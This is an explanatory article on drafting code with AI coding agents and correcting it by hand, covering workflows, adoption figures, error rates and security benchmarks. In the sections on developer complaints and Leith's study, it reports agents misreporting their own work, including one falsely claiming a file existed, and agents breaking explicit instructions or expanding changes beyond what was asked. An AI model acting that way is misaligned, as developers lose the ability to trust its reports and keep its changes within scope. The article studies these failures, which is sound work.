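# Drafting code with a language model and correcting it by hand: how the workflow works and which errors get through

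## What it means to draft code with a model and finish it by hand

A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text, including source code, and generates new text in response to a request. When a developer drafts code with a model and corrects it by hand, the model writes most of the code, and the developer reads it, changes it, tests it, and decides whether it goes into the project. By mid-2026 many professional programmers worked this way or close to it. The remaining disagreements are mostly about how much of the correcting still needs a person and which mistakes that person misses.

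### One task, from request to merge

Suppose a developer maintains a shop's website and wants the checkout page to accept discount codes. She writes a request, called a prompt, saying that each code should take a percentage off the total and stop working after its expiry date. She gives the prompt to a coding agent, a language model that can read and edit files and run commands in a project on its own. Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, are two widely used coding agents.

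*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 working sessions from developers who had agreed to log them publicly. In a typical run, the agent reads and searches files before it edits code and runs build commands. More than 45% of the agents' actions were commands to the operating system, a larger share than edits. When the agent stops, the new code it leaves in the project is the draft until a person changes or approves it.

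The developer opens the diff, a listing of every line the agent added or removed. Suppose she notices that a customer can enter the same code five times and push the total below zero. She can type the missing check into the file herself, which is hand-editing, or tell the agent what is wrong and let it change its own code, which is re-prompting. A re-prompt doesn't have to name a fault. Simon Willison, who maintains the open-source tool Datasette and blogs about coding with models, gave an example in July 2026. He was adding a feature to a database library with GPT-5.6 Sol, and he asked the model to try the new option manually and look for bugs, in addition to the automated tests it had already written. This turned up two minor problems.

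Tests are small programs that run the code and compare the result with the expected one. Agents often write these too. If an agent misreads "after its expiry date" when drafting the code, its tests may well contain the same mistake and pass.

Once the developer is satisfied, she makes a commit, which records a change to the project's code with a short message. She then opens a pull request, which proposes adding one or more commits to the main copy. In code review, a colleague or a program inspects the proposal, and when there are no more comments, somebody merges the changes.

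Practice is looser than this. Willison wrote in November 2026 that most of his own changes now reach him as pull requests that Claude Code or Codex has opened, and that "The PR is my unit of work". The commits therefore exist before he has settled on the result, and the author's reading and the review both happen in the pull request. A project with a single maintainer may have no second reader.

### Where "most of the way there" comes from

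In *The 70% problem* (December 2024), the software engineer Addy Osmani wrote that people who are not engineers can get about 70% of the way to a finished product surprisingly fast with a model, but then stall. They ask for a fix to a small bug, the fix breaks something else, and repairing that creates two more problems. Because they don't understand the code, they can only keep asking for fixes.

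Nobody measured the 70% figure. *Beyond Vibe Coding* (Osmani, 2025) attributes it to a post on X by Peter Yang, who was describing his own attempts "as a non-engineer" and complained of taking "one step forward and two steps backward". The book also applies the figure to professionals, saying that many of them find a first solution meets roughly 70% of the requirements. This is a different claim, and it is not based on a count either.

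Osmani's early 2026 follow-up, *The 80% Problem in Agentic Coding*, takes its figure from a post by Andrej Karpathy, a former researcher at OpenAI and Tesla. Karpathy had gone from about 80% manual coding in November 2025 to 80% agent coding in December. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* compares this reversal with his verdict on agents that October, "they just don't work". Karpathy's 80% is the share of his coding that agents did, while Yang's 70% was how close the product was to being finished. An agent can write all the code in a program that is still only half done, so the difference between the two numbers doesn't show how much the models improved. Osmani partly concedes this, writing that the shift is not really about percentages.

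He thought the kind of mistake had changed. Instead of syntax bugs, he now saw conceptual failures like those a hurried junior developer might make. The agent makes a wrong assumption early, doesn't check it, and builds a whole feature on it. It writes 1,000 lines where 100 would do, leaves old code behind, and goes along with contradictory instructions. He based this on Karpathy's list of complaints and what he had seen on his own teams, so it is also an informed impression, but unlike the percentages, it can be checked by counting errors.

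The 2024 essay also gives the clearest description of the workflow, which it calls "AI first draft". The model generates a basic implementation. The developer then reviews it, reorganises it into smaller parts by hand, adds thorough error handling, writes tests, and documents the main decisions. In Osmani's experience, senior engineers did this work constantly and questioned the model's design decisions, while juniors accepted more of the output unchanged and ended up with "house of cards code".

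By 2026 Osmani had changed his advice and recommended having the agent write the entire first draft, then review its own code in a fresh session, without the earlier conversation, before any human looked at it. Leaving more of the finishing to the model led to a problem he called comprehension debt, a borrowed term for the growing gap between the code a team owns and the code it understands. In an example from his own work, he skimmed a feature that Claude had written, saw that the tests passed, and merged it. Three days later he could not explain how it worked.

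### Vibe coding

The extreme form of this drift is called vibe coding. *Word: vibecoding, vibe coding* (O'Toole, 2025) traces the term to a post by Karpathy on 2 February 2025, which described a way of programming in which you "forget that the code even exists". Karpathy accepted every change the tool proposed and no longer read the diffs. He pasted error messages back without comment, and if a bug would not go away, he worked around it or asked for random changes until it did. He did not recommend this for serious work, but thought it was not too bad for "throwaway weekend projects".

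Within weeks people were using "vibe coding" for any programming with a model. Willison (2025), in *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)*, objected and defined it more narrowly as "building software with an LLM [large language model] without reviewing the code it writes". He called it software development even if a model wrote every line, as long as a developer then reviewed the code, tested it and could explain it to someone else. His rule for production code was never to commit anything he could not explain, a position he revisited in 2026.

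People who write about programming have kept Willison's distinction, but it has not held up in ordinary speech. Martin Fowler's *Vibe Coding* (2026) makes the same distinction, using "agentic programming" for when a model writes all the code but the programmer still reviews it and pays attention to its structure. Fowler regrets that many people now call both practices vibe coding, since they have different uses and consequences.

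Researchers also blur the meaning of vibe coding. Baumann and colleagues apply the label to sessions in which the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed lines, which was true of 41% of their sessions. This definition doesn't consider whether anyone read the code, and their data suggest that many people did. Even in these sessions, the most common type of user was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps a steady goal and corrects the agent in detail. Findings about vibe coding therefore depend on how the term is defined. Here it means that the code went unread.

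### From finishing a line to writing the pull request

Drafts written by models used to be short. Code completion, which GitHub Copilot made popular, proposes the next few lines to the developer, who accepts them or keeps typing. An agent works from a description of a task and can return a complete pull request. *Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of 128,018 GitHub projects, starts from this contrast and estimates that between 22% and 29% of the projects had adopted agents by 21 February 2026. An earlier round of the study found that commits written with an agent's help were larger than those written by humans alone.

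Anthropic introduced Claude Code on 24 February 2025, three weeks after Karpathy's post, but Willison (2026), in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, dates the arrival of a capable agent to the release of Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025. Before that, he had to correct the agent so often that it did not clearly speed him up. Opus 4.5 was the first model he had used with Claude Code whose default result was generally right. This is one person's experience, though Karpathy's reversal came in the same few weeks. Older studies need careful reading because results from before that winter describe tools that people had to correct much more.

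The broadest estimate of how much code models now write comes from JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026). JetBrains, which makes programming tools, asked more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026 about their previous month's work. On average, developers reported that agents wrote 47% of their code entirely, while they wrote 38% with some AI help and 27% by hand. (The total exceeds 100% because people answered in ranges and JetBrains averaged the midpoints.) About 22% of developers said agents wrote more than 80% of their code, while those working mainly in C and C++ still wrote 38% of theirs by hand.

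Two other sources give similar figures. DX's *State of AI Impact in Engineering* (2026) puts the share of AI-authored code across more than 500 organisations at 52.7% in the second quarter of 2026, up from 24% in the last quarter of 2025. DX sells software for measuring engineering teams, and its figure is based on what developers report. Its *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026) defines AI-authored code as code "generated by AI without major human rewrites" and treats the result more as an estimate of how much work people delegate than as a count of lines. Baumann and colleagues counted lines and found that agents had written 55.3% of those committed, but their developers are early adopters who chose to be logged. About half is therefore a fair summary for mid-2026, though each source defines the share differently. None of them separately measures code that a model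 drafts and a person then reworks. DX excludes such code if the rewriting was heavy, and a JetBrains respondent could have put it in either of two categories.

Individual companies report higher shares. According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*, that 75% is up from 25% in October 2024, and Google's engineers review the generated code. Beatrice Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code at Anthropic, says AI writes 100% of his code. Cherny has a product to promote, but he is describing a daily routine that his colleagues could contradict.

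*A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026) covers 5,682 open-source repositories behind the most heavily used software packages. Only 5.32% of the commits made in these repositories in July 2026 declared any AI involvement, up from 0.48% in August 2025. These figures are a lower bound, because many agents commit under the developer's own name and leave no mark. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) tied 850,157 commits to Claude Code by combining several kinds of trace, and a search for the agent's own account alone would have found 3.3% of them. Maintainers of critical packages may also be more cautious than the average developer, but commit records cannot show whether a maintainer avoided AI or used it without disclosing it.

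Longer drafts give the programmer more code to read. The median pull request in DX's sample grew from 44 lines to 72 between July 2025 and June 2026.

### Where an error can be caught

In the discount code example, the draft might compare each expiry date with the clock of a server in another time zone, so that codes stop working hours early for some customers. A better model may not make this mistake, or the agent may find it while trying out its own code. Otherwise, the developer may notice it when reading the diff, and then edit the code by hand or re-prompt the model. If the developer misses it, another person reviewing the code, who did not write the prompt, may ask which time zone the shop had in mind.

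Automated checks come next, although on many projects they run both before and after a human reviewer opens the pull request. They include the tests and static analysis, which searches code for known error patterns without running it. Static analysis is most useful for finding certain vulnerabilities, which are errors an attacker can exploit, such as a discount field that passes whatever a customer types straight into a database command. A second model may also review the change. A vibe coder doesn't read the code and usually skips human review, relying instead on these checks and any errors the agent catches.

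If the time-zone mistake gets through all of that, it is a surviving error, meaning an error in the committed code. It stays there until a customer complains and somebody either fixes it or adds a revert, a commit that undoes the earlier one.

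## What the model's first draft gets wrong

The time-zone error in the discount code is typical of the errors in first drafts. The draft enforced the expiry date it was given, but the request didn't include the time zone, which the shop's owner knew and never wrote down. A language model fills in missing details with whatever is common in the code it learned from. The common choice is usually right, so most of the draft is correct. Mistakes occur mostly where the right choice depends on the particular project, as with unusual inputs, rules about who may see what, and conventions the team follows but hasn't recorded.

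### A download page with one line missing

Suppose somebody asks for a page where logged-in users can download documents from a web application. In Flask, a widely used Python toolkit for websites, a model might well return this:

```python
@app.get("/documents/<int:document_id>")
@login_required
def download_document(document_id):
    document = Document.query.get_or_404(document_id)
    return send_file(document.path)
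```

The second line blocks anyone who has not logged in. The function then looks up the document by the number in the web address and sends the file, or returns "not found" if no such document exists.

The obvious test logs in a user, stores a document for her, requests it and checks that the file arrives. The function passes. A more careful tester repeats the request without logging in and expects a refusal, and the function passes again. But nothing in it checks whose document this is. A user who opens document 41, which is hers, can change the number in the address to 42 and read somebody else's. The missing line belongs just before the file goes out:

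```python
    if document.owner_id != current_user.id: abort(404)
```

The request covered logging in and downloading, and the draft does both. It left out that each document belongs to one person, probably because that seemed too obvious to mention. The model can't add an ownership check every time, because on a club's website that shares meeting minutes with all members, the check would be a bug. To catch the fault, a test has to log in a second user and request the first user's file, and anyone who thinks to write that test has already noticed the problem.

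Home Assistant, an open-source program for controlling household devices, once had a similar fault in code written by people. Compagna (2026), in *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot*, explains that the program served its error log through a route that skipped the login check, so anyone on the network could read it. Endor Labs, a company that sells code-security tools, had many coding agents write the feature again, and only Claude Code running Claude Fable 5.1 produced a safe version. The agent spent 38 turns reading before its first edit. One file it opened, separate from the one it had to change, held the code that serves static files, and at turn 24 the agent concluded that "static paths bypass the view auth check".

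### What developers object to

Karpathy's complaints, including that the agent makes wrong assumptions and never checks them, came from his own experience. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 20,574 sessions from 1,639 projects, recorded between September 2024 and April 2026, for episodes in which a developer pushed back against what the agent had done. GPT-5.4 extracted 29,896 candidates, and a second pass removed those the conversation did not support, leaving 16,118. Two people checked 200 of these and judged 93% genuine.

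GPT-5.4 then labelled each episode by what had gone wrong. One episode can have several labels, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| What the agent did | All episodes | Agents in a code editor | Agents on the command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 38.3% | 32.3% | 49.5% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% | 28.4% | 24.3% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% | 20.4% | 26.7% |
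| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% | 22.9% | 8.5% |
| Misjudged how the project works | 11.6% | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| Did more than the developer asked | 10.2% | 11.5% | 7.8% |
| Ran a malformed command | 2.9% | 2.1% | 4.3% |

The second row is closest to the wrong assumptions Karpathy described. In 44% of those episodes, the developer left an important gap in the request and the agent filled it with something plausible. One developer asked for pagination, meaning separate pages to click through, and got a list that kept loading as the user scrolled. The download page has the same kind of error, but its missing ownership check isn't visible on the screen as the scrolling list is.

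The first row fits this pattern less well, because in more than a third of the episodes the developer had stated the rule and the agent broke it anyway. Many of these rules were about how to do the work, such as not stopping to ask for confirmation, reusing the existing to-do list, or marking a task done only after the developer approved it. Others limited the size of the change. One developer wanted a small database edit to allow empty values in one column, and the agent expanded it into a full migration workflow. In about 5% of these episodes, the agent's habits overrode a stated preference. For example, it added checks for unusual inputs to a script that the developer wanted kept minimal and whose data had already passed validation. So a model may well add a check that is common in other people's code but useless in this project, and leave out one that the project needs.

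A test suite would catch few of these failures. A developer will refuse to merge a migration workflow that nobody asked for, even if it runs perfectly.

The percentages are shares of the complaints, and they don't measure how many drafts were faulty. Tang and colleagues could count only the faults that a developer noticed and mentioned. If a developer fixed the code by hand without comment, the log doesn't include the fix, so the row for faulty code probably understates how often people had to repair it. The sessions can't be used to compare models, because most logs don't include the model's name. Over the period, the overall rate of these episodes fell, while broken instructions and misreported work made up a growing share of them.

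### How often a draft contains an error

Measuring an error rate requires observing the drafting itself, because an error that the agent fixes before the commit doesn't appear in the project's history. In *Between the Commits*, Leith (2026) did this for a program that recovers the format of messages Apple's software sends internally. Claude Sonnet wrote all of the code, about 21,000 lines of Python plus tests of similar length, over several weeks and 678 instructions from a human user.

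Leith searched the session logs for cases where a test run failed, the agent edited something, and a later run of the same tests passed. Agents sometimes break code on purpose to check that a test fails when it should, so Claude Sonnet 5 read each case to separate deliberate breakage from real mistakes, and a person checked every mistake it reported. Of 105 occasions on which Claude wrote code, 15 (14.3%) introduced a real error that it corrected before committing. Only four of these errors were in the program itself. Eight were in newly written tests, and in the other three Claude had changed the code correctly but had not updated an older test.

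The rate is 3.8% if we count only errors in the program. That is low, but the method finds only errors that made a test fail, and Claude wrote the tests. If Claude made the same mistake in the program and in its test, that occasion counts as one of the 90 clean ones. The missing ownership check would have counted as clean too. The figure also comes from a single project with a patient and knowledgeable user, and a tool that decodes files has no customers whose data it must keep separate.

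Leith also used these logs to check Claude's accounts of its own work, splitting its replies into separate statements and comparing them with the code and its later history. Statements of simple fact were accurate 94.3% of the time, and explanations of why something had failed 89.3%. A reply usually contains several statements, and between a fifth and a quarter of the replies included at least one that was false. In one case, the user couldn't find a file, and Claude explained that it existed only in the agent's own protected environment, when every attempt to create it had failed. Anyone who reads the agent's summary instead of the diff is misled by errors like this one, and Tang and colleagues' figure for misreported work suggests that such errors are common elsewhere.

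### How the errors differ from human ones

People also forget edge cases and permissions, so a developer reading a draft needs to know whether its faults look like the ones she is used to. The largest comparison is *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* by Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026). They took functions that people had written for open-source projects in Python, Java and C, and had three families of models write their own versions from each function's docstring (the short comment that describes what it does). This gave them 787,562 pairs. They ran static analysis on both versions to find defects and vulnerabilities, then sorted the findings into standard categories to compare human and model code across languages.

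The models' functions had about half as many lines and branches as the human ones. A branch is a point where the code does something different in a special case, so the models' functions handled fewer special cases. The models may have overlooked some of them, or the docstrings may not have mentioned them. Human functions in mature projects often gain branches over the years as users report odd behavior, and docstrings seldom mention these cases. The comparison can't separate the two explanations, but either way, somebody who replaces an old function with a fresh draft loses the handling of those cases.

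The defects also differed in kind. Human code had the problems of old, much-revised software, while model code had simple, repetitive ones, such as a function that accepts a value and never uses it. In Python and Java, the models' code had more vulnerabilities than the human code, and more severe ones. In C, however, it had fewer severe memory-handling errors, a long-standing weakness of human C programmers.

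Most of these results describe older models: OpenAI's GPT models, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder. Improta and colleagues also ran Claude Opus 4.8, released in 2026, on 600 of the tasks that had caused the most trouble. The analysers found defects in about two thirds of its answers and security problems in about one third. In every language, most answers still had at least one reported problem. Ordinary work should produce lower figures, because the researchers picked hard tasks and the analysers also report minor problems.

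Gao, Tahir and colleagues (2026) reviewed 126 studies in *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* and found that functional bugs, where the code runs but does the wrong thing, were one of the two kinds that researchers reported most often. They also describe a small survey of 34 practitioners and researchers. Most respondents thought that the typical bugs in model code were easy to spot, especially with an editor that checks code as they type. Misunderstood requests, unconfirmed assumptions and forgotten edge cases were hard to spot, and looked more like mistakes that developers make themselves. As models make fewer of the easily spotted mistakes, these harder ones will make up a larger share of the bugs that remain.

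### Code that works and code that is secure

A draft can pass its tests and still be wrong. This is easiest to measure in security, because researchers can attack the code and see what happens. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called SusVibes. They collected more than 20,000 commits in which developers had fixed a vulnerability, and narrowed them down to 186 tasks in Python projects. For each task, they went back to the version just before the fix, removed the flawed feature, and had a model write a request describing only what the feature should do. The agent under test writes the feature from that request, and hidden tests check whether it works and, separately, whether the old vulnerability has come back.

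Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025, running in the SWE-agent framework, was the combination that produced working code most often. It solved 57.0% of the tasks, but its code was both working and secure in only 11.8% of all tasks, so almost four in five of its working solutions were vulnerable. In one case, the agent rewrote the function that checks passwords in Django, a large Python web framework. When an account had no usable password, the agent's version answered immediately. The original developers had fixed this by making the function run a dummy check, so that every answer takes about the same time. Without that delay, an attacker who measures response times can work out which usernames exist. Ordinary tests would not reveal the flaw, since the answer itself is correct.

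Endor Labs has extended SusVibes to 200 tasks and keeps testing new models. Its scores call for caution because the company sells protection against this problem and because some models have seen the published fixes in training. According to Compagna, Endor Labs looks for signs that a model copied or remembered a fix and counts those solutions as failures. This lowered Fable 5.1's secure score from 41.3% to 37.4%, so the model's unaided ability probably lies between the two.

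The table shows scores for Anthropic's models, all run in the Claude Code agent, from tests that Endor Labs published between February and September 2026. The three latest scores come from Haynes (2026), *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*, and the older ones from Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*. The last column is the share of working solutions that were also secure, calculated from the other two columns.

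| Model | Works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 45.3% | 6.1% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 68.7% | 8.4% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 10.6% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 16.8% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73.7% | 14.5% | 20% |
| Claude Fable 5.0 | 60.3% | 19.6% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 44% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |

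Up to Opus 4.6, the models got much better at producing working code, but the share of that code that was secure hardly changed. It then roughly tripled. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, running in Codex, produced working code 82.1% of the time and code that was both working and secure 34.1% of the time, so 41.5% of its working code was secure. Haynes argues that because models from two laboratories reached almost the same share, the cause is more likely a property of the problem than a weakness of one model. Two results from one month are weak evidence for that, given how fast the share had been rising. His other point is better supported. Of Fable 5.1's 156 working patches, 67 were secure, and a developer who looks only at the functional tests can't tell which ones.

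These rates don't carry over to everyday code. Every task in SusVibes is one that a human developer once got wrong, so those developers would score zero on the same tasks. The benchmark shows how models do on error-prone tasks, but not how often a typical draft has a vulnerability or whether the models do worse than people.

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, October 2026), a second benchmark, helps to explain which vulnerabilities get through. It builds three tasks of increasing size from each of 150 real vulnerabilities in seven languages. The tasks ask the agent to fill in a function, write a whole file, or rebuild a larger part of the project, and they never mention security. Six agents tried all 450 tasks without human help, and five of them produced working code about nine times in ten. Claude Fable 5 did best on security, with working and secure code for 25.1% of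 the tasks. In 57 of the 150 cases, no model produced a secure version at any size.

The results differ sharply by type of defence. Pooled over the six models, the agents got memory safety right in 34.3% of attempts, because the checks it needs sit next to the code that uses the memory, and careful code contains them anyway. This fits Improta and colleagues' finding for C. The success rate was 18.3% for access control, which includes the download page. It was lowest for information exposure, where the program must know which data to withhold, and the agents succeeded in one of 144 attempts. Wu and colleagues conclude that current agents secure code as a by-product of writing it well, and rarely think ahead to how people will use or attack it.

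A thorough draft can still contain a security flaw. One task asked for a service that imports archives and reads each entry as YAML, a common text format for settings. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, read eleven files for context, wrote 207 lines of Java, and built its own test program. The program exposed a bug with corrupt archives, which the model fixed before adding more checks. Its code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests, because it used the Java library's standard YAML reader. That reader creates whatever objects the file specifies, and the file comes from whoever uploads it. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the library's safe reader instead, a difference of about one line.

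Some of the insecure code came from training data. Security experts reviewed 20 failed attempts by each model and found that GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced the original project's code from memory, including the vulnerability. Claude Fable 5 did this even more often. This may also explain why security scores stayed level or rose as the tasks got bigger, although more of the larger programs failed to work. An agent that fills a gap in existing code works within the old structure, which makes the old mistake easier to repeat, while an agent that writes the whole module chooses its own design. Taking more turns didn't help much. Fable 5 took the fewest turns and secured the most tasks, and for most models the secure solutions took about as many turns as the vulnerable ones.

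### Whether it helps to ask for secure code

Stating a requirement in the prompt can keep a draft from leaving it out. Wu and colleagues tested this on four of the models they studied by adding one sentence to every task, asking for a secure implementation free of plausible vulnerabilities. The share of GPT-5.6 Sol's code that was both working and secure rose from 24.7% to 46.2%. Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3 gained about 16 points each, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only one. The share of working code barely changed. This is a large effect for one added sentence, though most of the results were still insecure.

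Zhao and colleagues had found much less when they tried two kinds of help with Claude Sonnet 4. In one, the agent first chose the likely weaknesses from a list and wrote the code with those in mind. In the other, the researchers told the agent which type of weakness the task involved. Secure solutions rose from 11.8% to 14.5% when the agent chose and to 15.1% when the researchers told it. Working solutions fell from 57.0% to 50.0% and 55.4%, respectively. Some vulnerable solutions became secure, but some that had been both working and secure stopped working, apparently because the agent concentrated on the threat and neglected the feature. *SecureVibe* (2026), an attempt to train a smaller open model to write secure code, found the same trade-off. A variant that received security hints produced working code less often.

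The two results conflict less than they seem to. In SusVibes even the baseline included a general reminder to consider security, so Zhao and colleagues measured what more specific hints add to it. Wu and colleagues compared a reminder with no reminder. Their models were also about a year newer, and the effect of a hint depends on what the model can do with it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's single point suggests that a reminder helps only a model that can already write secure code but does not do so unprompted.

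Einstein, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SecureForge*, used a more laborious method and had a program search for the wording. They had a model write harmless-looking programming requests that might lead to each weakness on a public list of the most dangerous ones in software. They kept the requests that produced vulnerable code, according to Semgrep, a static-analysis tool. To get more variety, the program repeatedly rephrased each request. It always accepted a new wording that produced vulnerable code more often, and accepted one that did so less often with a probability equal to the ratio of the two rates. This kept the search near wordings that often produced vulnerable code without letting it settle on one, and yielded 80,000 requests. Finally, an optimiser repeatedly rewrote the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before any request, using Semgrep's reports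 after each round to see which lines of code had been flagged.

On 250 new requests, models told to write secure production code and given the names of the weaknesses to avoid still produced vulnerable code 23% of the time on average. Optimised system prompts cut the vulnerability rate by up to 48%, and the code passed its tests about as often as before, or slightly more often. The models were from early 2026 and included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The prompts also worked on 203 tasks from real agent sessions that were not used in the optimisation. Finding a prompt cost about $150 per model.

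So wording can help without breaking the code, which SusVibes had left in doubt. How much it helps is less certain. Einstein and colleagues tested single answers in Python, not agents working through a project, and they built their requests to provoke vulnerabilities. They also used the same scanner, Semgrep, to guide the optimiser and grade the result, so a prompt that gets a model to avoid the patterns Semgrep recognises will score well even if it doesn't prevent the errors Semgrep misses.

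The download page probably falls into that second group. A scanner that looks for known patterns can't identify who owns a document, and a general reminder doesn't specify it. In Wu and colleagues' test, the reminder raised the three stronger models to about 50% on memory safety, file paths and the reading of untrusted data, but scores on information exposure stayed near the bottom. None of these experiments gave the agent the missing rule, that each document belongs to one user and nobody else may download it. Stating that rule would very likely have produced the missing line, but somebody would have had to think of it first.

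## How developers correct a draft by hand

A developer who spots the missing ownership check on the download page can keep the draft, edit it, re-prompt the model, or discard the draft and write the function herself. Here the choice is easy because the fix is one line and she knows where it goes. Typing it takes less time than describing it to the model and reading a new version. The choice is harder when the fault spans several files, or when the page doesn't work correctly and she can't see why.

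### What people change

Liang, Bairathi and colleagues (2026) published DECODE, the first public dataset of real hand edits to model-written code, in *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code*. It holds 53,614 edits by 1,141 developers, mostly in Python. The developers agreed to share their code while using a VS Code extension that offered completions from 20 models. After a developer accepted a completion, the extension saved the open file every time they paused for one second.

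The researchers then located the completion in each saved snapshot, even as the code around it changed. They matched files by the lines they shared, dropped snapshots saved within ten seconds of the previous one, and used Git's comparison tool to follow the completion's lines from one snapshot to the next. This produced 5,831 series, with a median of four snapshots per series over about 50 minutes. They also traced 125 pairs of snapshots by hand and found that the automatic method had detected 94.7% of the edits.

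Liang and colleagues identified four kinds of edit by reading 30 of the series, then used GPT-5 mini to label the rest. Its labels matched those of human raters on 94% of a sample.

| Kind of edit | Share of snapshots | Average time after acceptance | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing what the code does | 56% | 59 minutes | Adding a method or changing a condition |
| Improving its quality | 14% | 28 minutes | Adding a missing closing bracket |
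| Customising it | 10% | 49 minutes | Renaming a variable to match the rest of the file |
| Removing it | 9% | 24 minutes | Deleting the completion or commenting it out |

(The shares add up to 89%. The model could also label a line as unchanged, which probably accounts for the rest.)

The 56% includes both repairs to wrong logic and extensions to code that was correct but incomplete, so it is not an error rate. Edits were somewhat more frequent at the beginning and end of completions, where developers extend the completion or connect it to the surrounding code.

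Developers abandoned 31% of the completions within 15 minutes, and the amount of editing dropped steeply after that. In 21% of cases, their first edit removed the completion. Some tried to customise the code before giving up on it, and removal was most common after the first attempt. Most completions were either kept almost intact or removed. In 36% of cases, the developer's own additions made up less than 5% of the final code.

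The real split between intact and deleted completions may be less sharp. To make sure that a snapshot still showed the same piece of code, the researchers kept it only if it scored at least 0.68 on a measure of similarity to the original, with an exception for completions that had disappeared entirely. About a third of the snippets fell below the threshold. Heavily rewritten completions would therefore tend to drop out of the data, while intact and deleted ones stayed in.

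DECODE also has no tests for the code it contains, so it can't show whether an edit removed or introduced an error, or whether the completions that people left alone were correct. The faulty download page would look like a success in this dataset if the developer missed the problem and left the code unchanged. The completions were short and came from models released between mid-2024 and February 2025. An agent's draft is much longer, and developers can keep parts of it (about 44% of agent-written code survived in Baumann and colleagues' sessions).

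### Editing or asking again

Google's developers had a tool that let them select code, type an instruction such as "simplify this", and accept or reject the result. Nam, Omran and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting LLMs for Code Editing*, studied a month of the tool's logs from early 2025 to see what regular users did next. They counted an action only if it came within ten minutes and in the same part of the code.

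After accepting a change, developers most often started deleting (32.9%) or typing (28.7%), and others cite the combined 62% as the rate of direct editing. Developers sent the tool another request 11.9% of the time. After rejecting a change, they started typing 33.5% of the time and sent another request 24.3% of the time.

The 62% is a share of the follow-up actions the researchers could count. If a developer accepted a change and moved on to another file, the logs recorded no follow-up, so the figure leaves that change out. Liang and colleagues cite the figure as the share of prompted code that needs manual changes, which is more than the logs support. The logs do show that when Google's developers kept working on code they had just accepted, they edited it directly about five times as often as they asked the model to change it.

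When developers re-prompted, they put little effort into it. About 7% of some 100,000 requests repeated the previous prompt word for word, in rare cases up to 13 times. To find out what the prompts were missing, Nam and colleagues gave a language model 72 failed requests, along with the code each developer eventually wanted, and had it write better prompts. With these, the tool produced the wanted result in 43 cases. The original prompts most often lacked a specific detail, such as a name or a value, or a statement of how to make the change.

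A re-prompt can therefore repair many bad drafts if it supplies what the first prompt left out. But the improved prompts came from a model that had seen the answer. A developer who can write such a prompt already knows the fix, and typing a small fix is usually quicker than prompting for it.

### Looking for the fault

Before correcting a draft, a developer has to find out what is wrong with it. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, observed this in a lab, using an eye tracker and recording every action in the editor. (This study is separate from the 2026 one on developers' complaints.) The 28 participants, mostly students, worked on three small Java programs partly written by GitHub Copilot. The researchers had chosen prompts that led Copilot to make typical mistakes, so everyone started with the same 12 bugs.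 One bug, in a zoo program, gave the lion feathers.

Participants mostly corrected generated code the way they would correct anyone's. Many read all of it first, and some stepped through the logic in their heads. They preferred inserting print statements and running the program to using the debugger, by about three to one. Other habits were specific to generated code. They kept looking back and forth between the code and the comment they had used as Copilot's prompt, apparently to check one against the other. When a block had many faults, they tended to delete it and start again. One participant who had spent a long time fixing details in Copilot's code said that next time it might be better to delete everything and write it by hand.

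In one study, researchers told only half of the 28 participants that Copilot had written the code. Of the 14 they didn't tell, 11 never realised. Those who knew fixed 57.7% of the bugs on average, against 44.6% for those who didn't, and they also reported more effort and looked at the code for longer. Knowing where a draft came from seems to make people check it more carefully. This should help a developer who has just prompted for the draft, but a colleague who reviews it later may not know that a model wrote it.

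Even the better group left more than 40% of the bugs in the code, although their only task was to check and repair it and they had written instructions describing what it should do. Professionals would probably do better than these students, many of whom had just finished an introductory Java course. The students also had 20 minutes for each program and no internet access. However, errors in current drafts are seldom as easy to spot as a lion with feathers.

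### Two steps back

People who can't find the fault in the code can only re-prompt, and may end up in the loop of fixes that Osmani called the "two steps back" pattern. Suppose the owner of the shop with the discount codes built the site with a model and can't read the code. Customers complain that their codes expire hours early, and he tells the model. The model, which still hasn't been given the shop's time zone, extends every code by a day. The complaints stop, but now expired codes work. When he reports that, the model adds a second date check at payment. Customers then see a discount at checkout that disappears from the final bill.

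Each fix removes the reported symptom and is reasonable on its own. But the original error, a comparison with the wrong clock, remains, and the later changes build on it. A developer reading the first fix would have seen that adding a day has nothing to do with time zones.

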